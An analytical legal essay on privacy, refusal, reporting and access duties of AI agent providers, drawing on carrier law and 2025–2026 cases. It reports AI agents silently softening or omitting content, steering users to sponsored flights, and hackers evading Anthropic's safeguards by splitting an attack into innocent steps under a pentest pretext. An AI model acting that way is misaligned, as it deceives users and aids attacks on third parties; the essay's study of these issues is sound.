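In October 2025 Forbes reported what it called the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI for user data. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) explains that an undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of several child-abuse websites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the answers. Investigators did not know his name, so they gave OpenAI the exact wording and asked whose account it came from. OpenAI sent them a spreadsheet in response.

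Pfefferkorn thinks this warrant was properly limited, because investigators had good evidence against one person, and the long, distinctive answers made it very unlikely that the search would identify someone else. But a company that can find one account from a prompt can presumably find every account that used it. Police already ask Google for everyone who searched for a certain address, and the results might include an arsonist but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. A "reverse prompt warrant" would ask an AI company for everyone who used a certain prompt. If someone attacked a guest near Ruth's hotel, police could ask for everyone whose agent had looked for a room on that street, and her provider could also tell them where each person was travelling from and whom they planned to meet.

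OpenAI still receives few government requests for user data. It received 71 in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. Such requests could grow quickly, judging by Google's experience with "geofence" warrants, which seek data identifying every phone near a crime scene. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) is the most important recent ruling on such searches. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police got a geofence warrant for phones within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Google first produced anonymous data on 19 devices. Police wanted more data on all 19, but Google insisted that they narrow the list, and they settled for nine. They eventually obtained three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

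The government argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing his location with Google. It relied on the third-party doctrine, which the Court had used in the 1970s to let police obtain bank records and lists of dialled numbers without a warrant. Six justices concluded that obtaining his location history was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. Five of them joined an opinion that compared the data to emails, documents and calendars, which people consider their own even when a company stores them. According to that opinion, people do not share private information, in the relevant sense, "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

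This reasoning fits an agent well, because Ruth lets her agent work from her emails and calendar only to get an ordinary errand done. In *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, the law firm Paul, Weiss also interprets the decision as applying beyond location data. But the ruling was about location, and lower courts may read it narrowly. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, contrasts *Chatrie* with *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected Google searches.

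The Court also did not decide whether the warrant was valid, so *Chatrie* leaves open how many innocent people's data one warrant may cover. In a separate opinion that one other justice joined, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have held the later stages unlawful because police chose whom to examine more closely without going back to a judge. Missouri's supreme court had a similar worry in 1880 when it refused to enforce a demand for fifteen months of telegrams.

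A provider can also reduce what police can get by storing less. In 2025 Google moved location histories from its servers to users' phones, and told the Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. This is harder with agents, because much of their usefulness comes from remembering the user. Governments can also get data in other ways. OpenAI's *Government Requests for User Data* also covers emergency disclosures to prevent death or serious injury, and secret national security demands, which the law lets the company report only in broad ranges.

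### Why confidentiality is not privilege

Suppose Ruth cancels her room and the hotel sues her for the price. The hotel's lawyers could ask her to produce the messages in which she asked her agent how to get out of paying. A duty of confidentiality would stop her provider from volunteering those messages, but it would not let Ruth refuse a valid demand from a court. To refuse, she would need an evidentiary privilege, such as the one that protects what clients tell their lawyers. A bank owes its customers confidentiality, but they have no privilege over their bank statements.

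In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) considered whether attorney-client privilege covers conversations with an AI model. Bradley Heppner, a financier charged with fraud, had used Claude to think through his case after he received a grand jury subpoena. The FBI found about 31 documents recording the exchanges when it searched his home, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). Heppner argued that he had meant to share them with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff let prosecutors have the documents, noting that neither he nor the parties had found an earlier ruling on the question.

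The judge held that Heppner's exchanges with Claude were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer. He added that the exchanges were not confidential and that Heppner was not seeking legal advice from a lawyer. He also rejected an argument based on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, think he applied the law wrongly. Courts already extend the privilege to people who help a client talk to her lawyer, such as interpreters and accountants, if the help is "necessary, or at least highly useful". Either the client or the lawyer can bring in the helper. On this view, Ruth's conversation could be privileged if she needed the agent to organise her story for a lawyer, but asking it for a second opinion would usually not be enough. Roth and Wexler also point out that the federal work-product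 rules protect documents made by the parties themselves, as well as by their lawyers. Two federal courts accepted similar arguments in 2026 from people representing themselves, although in one case the ruling on this point may not have been essential to the outcome.

Roth and Wexler admit that Heppner might have lost under their test too. They also don't think privilege can stop a search. In June 2026 another New York judge refused to let a claim of privilege block a warrant for a defendant's ChatGPT prompts. A court can still protect privileged material after police collect it, for instance by appointing someone to sort through it before prosecutors do.

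Altman wants the law to go further and create an "AI privilege", because he thinks talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, answers that privileges protect relationships with people who have enforceable duties and can lose their licences, whereas a company can rewrite its terms of service. He also worries that people would run incriminating documents through a chatbot to make them secret, and that AI companies would use the privilege to hide how their systems behave. This last point is especially strong for agents, because if Ruth's conversation with her agent were privileged and the privilege belonged to the provider, a hotel that accused the provider of steering might never see the evidence.

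Robbins would rather have legislatures limit how long companies keep sensitive conversations and what they use them for, with judges supervising disclosure. That would help far more people than a privilege, since few users will ever be in court over what they told an agent, and it would leave fewer records for anyone to demand. Deleting old conversations is not always enough, because a court can order a company to keep them. In 2025, the judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted several months and affected millions of people who had nothing to do with the case.

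### The person who never agreed

Unlike Ruth, Daniel did not choose the agent. His best argument is that the provider is eavesdropping on him, and similar arguments have had some success in court.

In 2013 people who did not use Gmail sued Google for scanning emails they sent to Gmail users, partly to select advertisements. Google argued that anyone who sends an email must expect the recipient's email company to process it. Judge Lucy Koh refused to dismiss the case. She held that people without Gmail accounts had not agreed to the scanning merely by writing to someone who had one, and that the law's exception for a company's ordinary business covered only interception connected to delivering the mail. The case weakened the next year when she refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a group, because people's knowledge of the scanning varied. Google stopped using Gmail messages to personalise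 advertisements in 2017.

More recent suits concern AI that listens to calls. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who called companies such as Verizon and Hulu complained that a Google system had transcribed the calls and suggested replies to the staff. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a woman phoned in an order to a Domino's restaurant and reached an AI assistant from another company, ConverseNow. Federal judges in California let both cases proceed in 2025. Another suit, filed that August, accuses Otter.ai of recording people in online meetings because one participant used its note-taking software, and of training on the recordings.

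All of these cases rely on California law, which protects every party to a call. The main dispute is whether the AI company is a tool or a third party. If Ruth records a call on her own machine, the machine's manufacturer isn't eavesdropping. Some judges consider an AI company an eavesdropper only if it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Others, including the judge in *Ambriz*, ask whether it could. The capability test gives a provider a good reason to limit its own access through contracts and product design. But under that test, a company that has kept its promise not to use the data can still count as an eavesdropper.

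Daniel would have a fair claim under these cases if Ruth's agent silently joined a call with him in California and the agent's provider could train on the recording. Ruth might be liable too. His claim over an ordinary email would be much weaker, because wiretap law mainly covers messages in transit, and the agent usually reads them after they arrive. Federal law also allows interception with one party's consent, which Ruth has given.

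### The telephone rule, line by line

The table compares the duties of an American telephone company with those of an agent provider such as Ruth's.

| Question | Telephone company | Agent provider |
|---|---|---|
| May it read or listen to provide the service? | Yes, as far as the work requires | Yes, and the agent usually has to read everything it handles |
| May staff sample conversations? | Only for mechanical or quality checks | Yes, for the purposes in its terms, often including improving the model |
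| May it use the contents to develop products? | Not beyond what the service requires, unless a party to the call consents | Usually yes, unless the user opts out |
| May it use records of whom the customer deals with for advertising? | Only with the customer's approval | Depends on its terms |
| May it give the contents to other companies? | Only in narrow cases, or with a party's consent | The same in principle, but its terms can secure broad consent in advance |
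| What do police need to get the contents? | A wiretap order for live calls | A warrant, if Pfefferkorn is right |
| Is the other person protected? | Yes, though one party's consent is enough under federal law | Rarely, because the user's consent normally covers the agent |
| What can a victim recover? | Often $10,000 or more | $1,000 or more for a knowing, unlawful disclosure; little for the provider's own use |

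The two sets of rules are most similar on disclosure and differ most on how the company itself may use what it learns. Telephone law prohibits such use with listed exceptions, while an agent provider mostly writes its own permissions and leaves users to object. A wiretap claim by Ruth would usually also fail, because her messages to the agent are messages to the provider, and a company can't eavesdrop on a conversation it is part of.

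The telephone rule would not work unchanged for agents, because an operator could connect a call without remembering it, while Ruth wants her agent to remember that she dislikes main roads. A version for agents could let the provider store her preferences for her next trip but require it to ask her before training on them.

### Communications secrecy in Europe

European law gives Daniel more protection on paper. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires EU countries to prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting communications without the consent of "the users concerned". The plural suggests that Ruth's consent is not enough. In December 2020 the directive's coverage expanded from telephone companies to include internet services that carry messages between people, such as WhatsApp and Gmail.

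The rules for messaging services concern exchanges between people, so they probably don't cover a conversation between Ruth and her agent. They do cover Daniel's email while it travels, but lawyers disagree about how far the protection continues after it reaches her mailbox. The European Commission proposed a regulation in 2017 that would have updated these rules, but abandoned it in 2025 after governments and the European Parliament failed to agree.

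The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fills part of the gap, because it protects Daniel's personal data wherever the provider keeps it. The law exempts individuals' purely personal activities, but not the companies that provide the tools for them, and Ruth's work trip may not count as purely personal. The provider needs a legal ground to process Daniel's messages. It could claim a legitimate interest in helping Ruth read her mail, but information about Daniel's health needs a stronger justification, such as his explicit consent.

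A strict reading would make almost any agent that reads mail unlawful, since nobody can ask every correspondent for permission before opening a message. A loose reading would let Ruth consent on behalf of everyone who has ever written to her. The most workable compromise is probably to let the agent read Daniel's email for Ruth's errand but prohibit the provider from using it for training, advertising or a profile of Daniel. The GDPR's rule that companies must collect data for specific purposes lends some support to this compromise. EU law is already stricter on advertising. Christakis notes that the Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data such as health, even with consent.

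### Agents inside encrypted messengers

Daniel could try to protect himself by using an encrypted messenger. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device and unscrambles it on the recipient's, so the company that carries it can't read it. An agent on Ruth's phone reads the message without breaking the encryption, because the phone has already unscrambled it. If the agent's model runs on the provider's servers, a readable copy goes there too. The provider may then keep that copy, and police who couldn't get one from the messaging company could serve a warrant on the agent provider.

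Ruth could always have forwarded Daniel's messages or shown them to a friend, but she would have had to decide to do so each time. An agent can copy every conversation automatically. In a group of twenty, one member's agent can expose what the other nineteen write. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messenger Signal, has warned that agents threaten the separation between apps that keeps messages private. In 2025 Signal began blocking screenshots in its Windows app by default so that Microsoft's Recall, which takes regular pictures of the screen, could not record conversations.

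If Ruth writes to the agent Muse in WhatsApp, Muse is the recipient, so encryption in transit does not hide her message from Meta. For some AI features that work on people's private chats, such as summaries, WhatsApp uses a system called Private Processing. According to Christakis, it handles the messages in a protected environment that relies on special hardware and that even WhatsApp can't see into. Such a system would keep Daniel's words from the company only until the agent acted on them, for example by emailing the hotel that he would arrive late.

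WhatsApp also has a setting that lets people in a chat stop others from exporting it or using its messages with WhatsApp's AI features. This is a sensible model for correspondents' rights because Daniel can object without knowing which agent Ruth uses. However, the setting can't stop an outside agent that reads the screen. A messaging company that made such a setting binding on every agent would also gain a way to keep out competitors' agents while promoting its own.

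### Hiding the user from the seller

An agent can also protect its user's privacy by keeping information from the businesses it deals with. It could compare prices without revealing who is asking, give the hotel a temporary email address and pay with a one-time card. This would make it harder for the hotel to learn that Ruth's employer is paying and raise the price because of it. Ruth will still have to identify herself at check-in, since French hotels must collect identity details from foreign guests for the police, but the price will already be agreed by then.

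This could also reduce discrimination. In a field experiment published in 2017, the economists Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky sent booking requests to about 6,400 Airbnb hosts in the US. Hosts were about 16% less likely to accept guests with names common among Black Americans than otherwise identical guests with names common among white Americans. If an agent had sent the requests and withheld each guest's name and photograph until the booking was final, hosts would have had much less to discriminate on.

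But hiding people's identities makes it harder to find discrimination that still occurs. A host might guess a guest's background from her home town or the dates of a religious holiday, and a regulator looking at anonymous requests could not compare how different groups fared. To measure discrimination on its site, Airbnb asked an outside partner to judge the race that guests' names and photographs suggested, because it had no other way to compare acceptance rates across races.

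The discrimination could also come from the agent. In the flight-booking experiments, models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off. An agent might similarly show worse hotels to people with certain names. Neither the hotels nor Ruth could notice, since each hotel would see only its own bookings and Ruth would see only her own shortlist. The provider would have the records needed to compare users, but to look for racial differences it would also have to know or guess each user's race, which a strict confidentiality rule would bar it from collecting.

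## When a provider may refuse, alter or report

Non-interference is the carrier duty that fits worst with keeping AI safe. A telephone company that connects a fraudster's call does not commit the fraud, but an agent could find the victim, write the message and move the money, in which case the provider's own software would be carrying out the fraud.

### Safety and the private veto

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and that the agent had done 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic believed the Chinese state was behind the attack. The hackers had split the job into innocent-looking steps and told the agent they were testing a client's defences. Anthropic closed their accounts and warned the targets. Under the telegraph rule, Anthropic would have had to keep the attack running until a court or the police stepped in.

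The law may even require a provider to stop its agent. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Islamic State's use of social networks did not mean the networks had aided one of its attacks. The Court compared them to telephone and email companies and stressed that they had been passive. A provider that knew its agent was helping hackers and let it continue would struggle to show that it was passive.

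The argument against letting providers refuse tasks at will is that they could block lawful conduct. In 2007 Verizon Wireless refused to carry text messages from NARAL, an abortion-rights group, to people who had signed up for them. Its policy excluded content that people might find "controversial or unsavory". Verizon reversed its decision within a day of a newspaper report, and other phone companies had accepted the messages. But three companies hold most of the market for agents. If all three refused the same lawful task, the effect would be close to a ban, even though no legislature had passed one. They could easily end up with similar rules, because a provider has more to fear from press coverage of a task it helped with than from complaints about a refusal.

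These arguments are mostly about different requests, and few people would defend either the hackers or Verizon. In the harder cases between them, the right answer depends on what the provider does. Refusing one task harms Ruth much less than closing her account or reporting her to the police.

### Refusing a task

Suppose Ruth hurts her back on the journey and asks her agent to have codeine delivered to the hotel. French pharmacies sell it only on prescription. A telegraph company would have sent her order and left the pharmacist to refuse it. Her agent might refuse to place the order, which would be a mistake if she had a prescription the agent had not seen. A provider's refusal is most valuable when nobody else can check the request before it takes effect, as with an attack on a company's network.

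Carriers could refuse customers who did not pay, or turn people away when they had no room, but they had little right to judge a customer's purpose. In *People v. Brophy* (1942), a California appeals court held that a telephone company could not refuse a customer suspected of supplying bookmakers with racing news, just as a railway could not refuse a passenger it suspected of travelling to commit a crime. Carriers had more discretion over extra services. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a telephone company keep lawful sex recordings off its network of paid messages.

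AI providers reserve much more discretion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes users agree to a usage policy. Any of these layers can cause a refusal, but only the policy is written for users to read. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, whereas Ruth would have no one at the provider to call about her codeine.

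Some grounds for refusal are unrelated to safety. The terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic have barred customers from using the companies' models to build competing ones. A telephone company could not have refused to connect calls between people planning a rival telephone company.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The most prominent dispute over refusal in 2026 was between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It concerned government procurement, and neither court that ruled on it treated Anthropic as a common carrier, but it is still a useful test of how far a duty to serve should go.

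American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not considered AI surveillance when they wrote existing law. The bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or block a forbidden use.

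On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military business, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on defence supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Using the Act would have been the closest thing to imposing a duty to serve, but after Anthropic refused, Hegseth issued the designation instead, under two laws.

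In August Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation, though she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models" shutting down during military operations. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), it held that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic retrains Claude for each new version, so it could restrict what the Pentagon's software does even without a remote switch.

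Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, so the September ruling was still the latest.

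Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, makes the best case against Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may decline military business, but not that it may become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". An army has good reason to avoid software whose maker might object halfway through a mission. But Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one. A provider's refusal is not much of a veto if the customer can go elsewhere. The argument is stronger when an ordinary person needs help with a lawful task and every good agent refuses it.

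A duty to serve modelled on carrier law would probably have allowed Anthropic's two bans, because carriers could choose which kinds of business to undertake and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. A duty to perform every lawful task would go much further by requiring a provider to supply its agent even for work it thought the agent could not do reliably.

### Closing an account

In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photographs as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police found that he had committed no crime, but the investigator could not reach him by phone or email because closing the account had cut off both. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google still refused to restore the account.

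Losing an agent could be just as disruptive. If Ruth's provider closed her account while she was in Lyon, she might lose her hotel confirmation, saved passwords and means of payment all at once.

In *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission* (1966), California's supreme court gave customers some protection against a rule that made telephone companies cut off anyone the police accused of using a line illegally. The court held that the police first had to persuade an impartial official, such as a magistrate, that they had good grounds. The customer then had to be given a prompt chance to challenge the accusation and have the line restored.

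AI providers need nobody's permission to cut off a user. OpenAI's terms of use in 2025 let it close an account if the user broke its rules, if the law required it, or if the person's use could cause harm, though users could appeal. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations with someone who seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several conversations end this way. A pause seems better than a permanent closure when the evidence is uncertain, because it does less damage if the company is wrong.

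A provider can also cut off a customer for business reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the supply of Claude to Windsurf, a coding-agent startup, with less than a week's notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd "for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Most suppliers would be similarly reluctant to sell to a competitor. A carrier duty on model suppliers would raise the question of whether they could still refuse customers for such reasons. In 1892 a federal court did not let a telephone company serve Western Union while refusing Western Union's competitor.

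### Changing or leaving out content

In December 2024 Apple's software condensed several BBC news alerts into one line for iPhone users. The line included a false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended its news summaries the next month. If Ruth's agent shortened Daniel's email and dropped the sentence asking for a quieter hotel, Daniel could not complain as the BBC did, because he would probably assume that Ruth had ignored him.

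Telegraph companies had to deliver a message's exact words, which no summary can do. California's penal code offers a more useful test, making it a crime to wilfully alter the "purport, effect, or meaning" of a telegraphic or telephonic message to someone's injury. Under a similar rule, an agent could cut Daniel's greetings but not his request. The rule would excuse honest mistakes like Apple's because they aren't wilful, so users would still need a way to see the original.

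Providers also leave information out on purpose. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, including how the attackers got their weapons. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and even to details available elsewhere online. The policy is reasonable, but a historian who received the shorter answer might assume it was complete unless ChatGPT mentioned the omission.

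In September 2025, OpenAI began switching some emotionally sensitive conversations to a different model, and users complained that it did so without warning. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would tell people which model was active if they asked, but people who had not noticed a change had no reason to ask.

Silent changes are worse than refusals in one important respect. If Ruth's agent refuses to write an angry complaint to the hotel, she can write it herself. If the agent quietly softens the complaint, she won't know why the hotel ignored it. Safety staff can fairly reply that an attacker who learns exactly what triggered a filter can find a way around it. But a provider can say that it has withheld something without explaining how it decided to.

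Filtering is easier to defend because most people want it. In 2018 the FCC classified text messaging as an information service, partly so that phone companies could keep blocking spam texts. A spam folder also keeps the messages it hides, so the recipient can check it for any she wanted. An agent that reads her mail and mentions only the important messages should likewise keep a list of the ones it leaves out.

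### Reporting a user to the police

American wiretap law lets a telephone company tell the police about a crime it overhears by accident, but its ban on random monitoring stops the company from listening for crimes. AI providers search for signs of danger, so they have many more opportunities to report people than telephone companies ever did.

The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may voluntarily disclose but makes an exception for emergencies. A provider may give a user's messages to an American government agency without a warrant if it believes in good faith that an emergency "involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. The exception does not oblige the provider to disclose them. Congress created the exception in 2001 and loosened it the next year by removing the requirement that the danger be immediate.

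Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. A large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. The statute does not require companies to search for the material, but many do. OpenAI made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced another detection tool in November 2026.

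A reporting duty works better for images than for threats. An abusive image is usually illegal in itself, although software can misclassify a photograph, as it did in the San Francisco father's case. Whether a sentence about killing someone is a threat depends on the context, because the writer could be a murderer, a novelist or a teenager showing off.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight victims died, five of them pupils, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

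O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the attacker's account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. They closed it for breaking the usage policy but did not tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second account, so closing the first had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT.

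The letter describes several changes, some of which OpenAI had begun before the attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. OpenAI may refer someone to the police even if the conversation does not reveal the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the new criteria would have led OpenAI to report the account it closed in June. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. Solomon later said that OpenAI would apply the new standards to past cases, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

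British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province accuses the company of failing to warn the police. It is hard to know whether a warning would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there, which were later returned. A report from OpenAI might have changed how they saw the risk, or they might have filed it without acting. Outsiders can't yet judge the reviewers' decision properly, because OpenAI has not published the conversations. The company is contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

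OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about one for every six million weekly users. It gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of the people were dangerous. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Anthropic also reports users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases within about six weeks and notes that Anthropic has published no threshold for either. In one, a user claimed on a Friday in August to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the police the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him.

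Requiring companies to report every alarming conversation, a tempting response to Tumbler Ridge, would lead them to report many harmless people. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one user in 100,000 would flag about 12,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. A company that faced penalties only for failing to report would pass many of them to the police to protect itself. People with violent thoughts might also stop asking for help. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist argues instead that companies should be open about their standards. His *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) quotes the threshold OpenAI used at the time, an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". But openness alone would leave companies to set the threshold. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, considers it a gap in the law that companies have no rules on what they must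 do after detecting alarming behaviour.

Agents make the problem harder because they read what other people write to their users. If Daniel joked in an email to Ruth that he would strangle their boss, the provider of Ruth's agent could report him even though he had never used its service. He would have had no chance to read the provider's rules and no account through which to appeal.

### Rules for refusing

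Telephone law now contains a good model for limiting refusals. The FCC lets phone companies block calls that their software flags as likely to be illegal or unwanted, provided they apply the test neutrally and let customers opt out. They must also send blocked callers a network signal about the block and give them a free way to object. The EU's Digital Services Act has similar rules for online content. Hosting companies must generally give reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account, and most platforms must offer an appeal and may not leave the decision to software alone. But a refused hotel booking is not hosted content, so the Act may not cover much of what agents do.

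Rules for agent providers could follow the same pattern but vary with the harm to the user.

| Act | Permitted grounds | What the user learns | How the user can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a task | A published list that applies to everyone | At once, that the agent refused and under which rule | A quick second check, with a person for repeated refusals |
| Closing an account | Serious or repeated breaches of the list | The rule and the conduct, in advance unless someone is in danger | A decision by a person within days; meanwhile, access to data and existing bookings |
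| Changing or omitting content | The user's instructions or the published list | A visible note wherever the provider's rules changed the result | Access to the original message, or a way to ask what kind of material is missing |
| Reporting someone | Legal duties and a published threshold for danger | That a report was made, once telling them is safe | A person reviews the case, and the company sends police any correction |

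A rule against silent alteration would probably do the most good for the burden it imposes. A provider could still withhold anything it considered dangerous, as long as the user knew to look elsewhere. A requirement to publish grounds would be weaker by itself, because a provider could publish a ground as vague as Verizon's "controversial or unsavory". Lawmakers would have to require specific grounds and exclude some, such as the user's politics or a commercial dispute.

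Explanations also have to be short. In 2022 a federal appeals court blocked part of a Florida law that required social networks to give a "thorough rationale" for each post they removed, because platforms that remove millions of posts could not reasonably comply. The Supreme Court later set that ruling aside for other reasons, but the practical problem remains. An agent can easily tell Ruth that it does not order prescription medicines, but her provider could not have a person review every refusal. In the table, human decisions are therefore reserved for cases where someone could lose an account or be visited by the police.

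These procedures would not settle which lawful tasks agents must perform. If Ruth's provider openly refused a lawful task, she could try another provider. If all the large providers refused it, she would at least have evidence to take to a legislature.

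## Whether other services must admit a user's agent

Even if Ruth's agent is loyal, discreet and willing to book the room, it can't do so if the booking site blocks it. Small telephone companies once had a similar problem, because their customers could call few people unless the operator of the large network agreed to connect. The legal remedy was interconnection, a duty on one network to let another connect on fair terms. For agents, that duty would fall mainly on the shops, marketplaces and messaging services they need to reach.

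American law does not currently require other services to admit a user's agent. Amazon has gone to court to argue that an agent breaks the law if it enters Amazon's store without permission.

### Amazon against Perplexity and Meta

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. The browsing happens on the user's computer. According to the court opinion excerpted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site.

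Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Its best precedent was Facebook's 2016 win against Power Ventures, a company that let people see several social networks in one place. Power Ventures had its users' permission to use their Facebook accounts, but kept using them after Facebook told it to stop. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney relied on that case and barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of a violation and that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court, suspended her order during the appeal.

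The Ninth Circuit threw out the order on 4 August. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judges reasoned that the hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, much as American agency law treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges. They thought a ban would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

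The ruling means Perplexity probably isn't hacking Amazon, but it does not oblige Amazon to let Perplexity in. The judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. An agent that browses from its provider's servers, instead of the user's computer, might also fare worse in court. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much the provider does. He also asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users. Suing customers would be terrible publicity, but Amazon could close their accounts without going to court.

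In September Amazon turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Shoppers saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. The next day Amazon filed a revised complaint against Perplexity, in which it also relied on contract and accused the company of misleading the appeals court. Meta is in an awkward position because Amazon had used Facebook's victory over Power Ventures as the precedent for keeping agents out.

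### Why a platform might refuse

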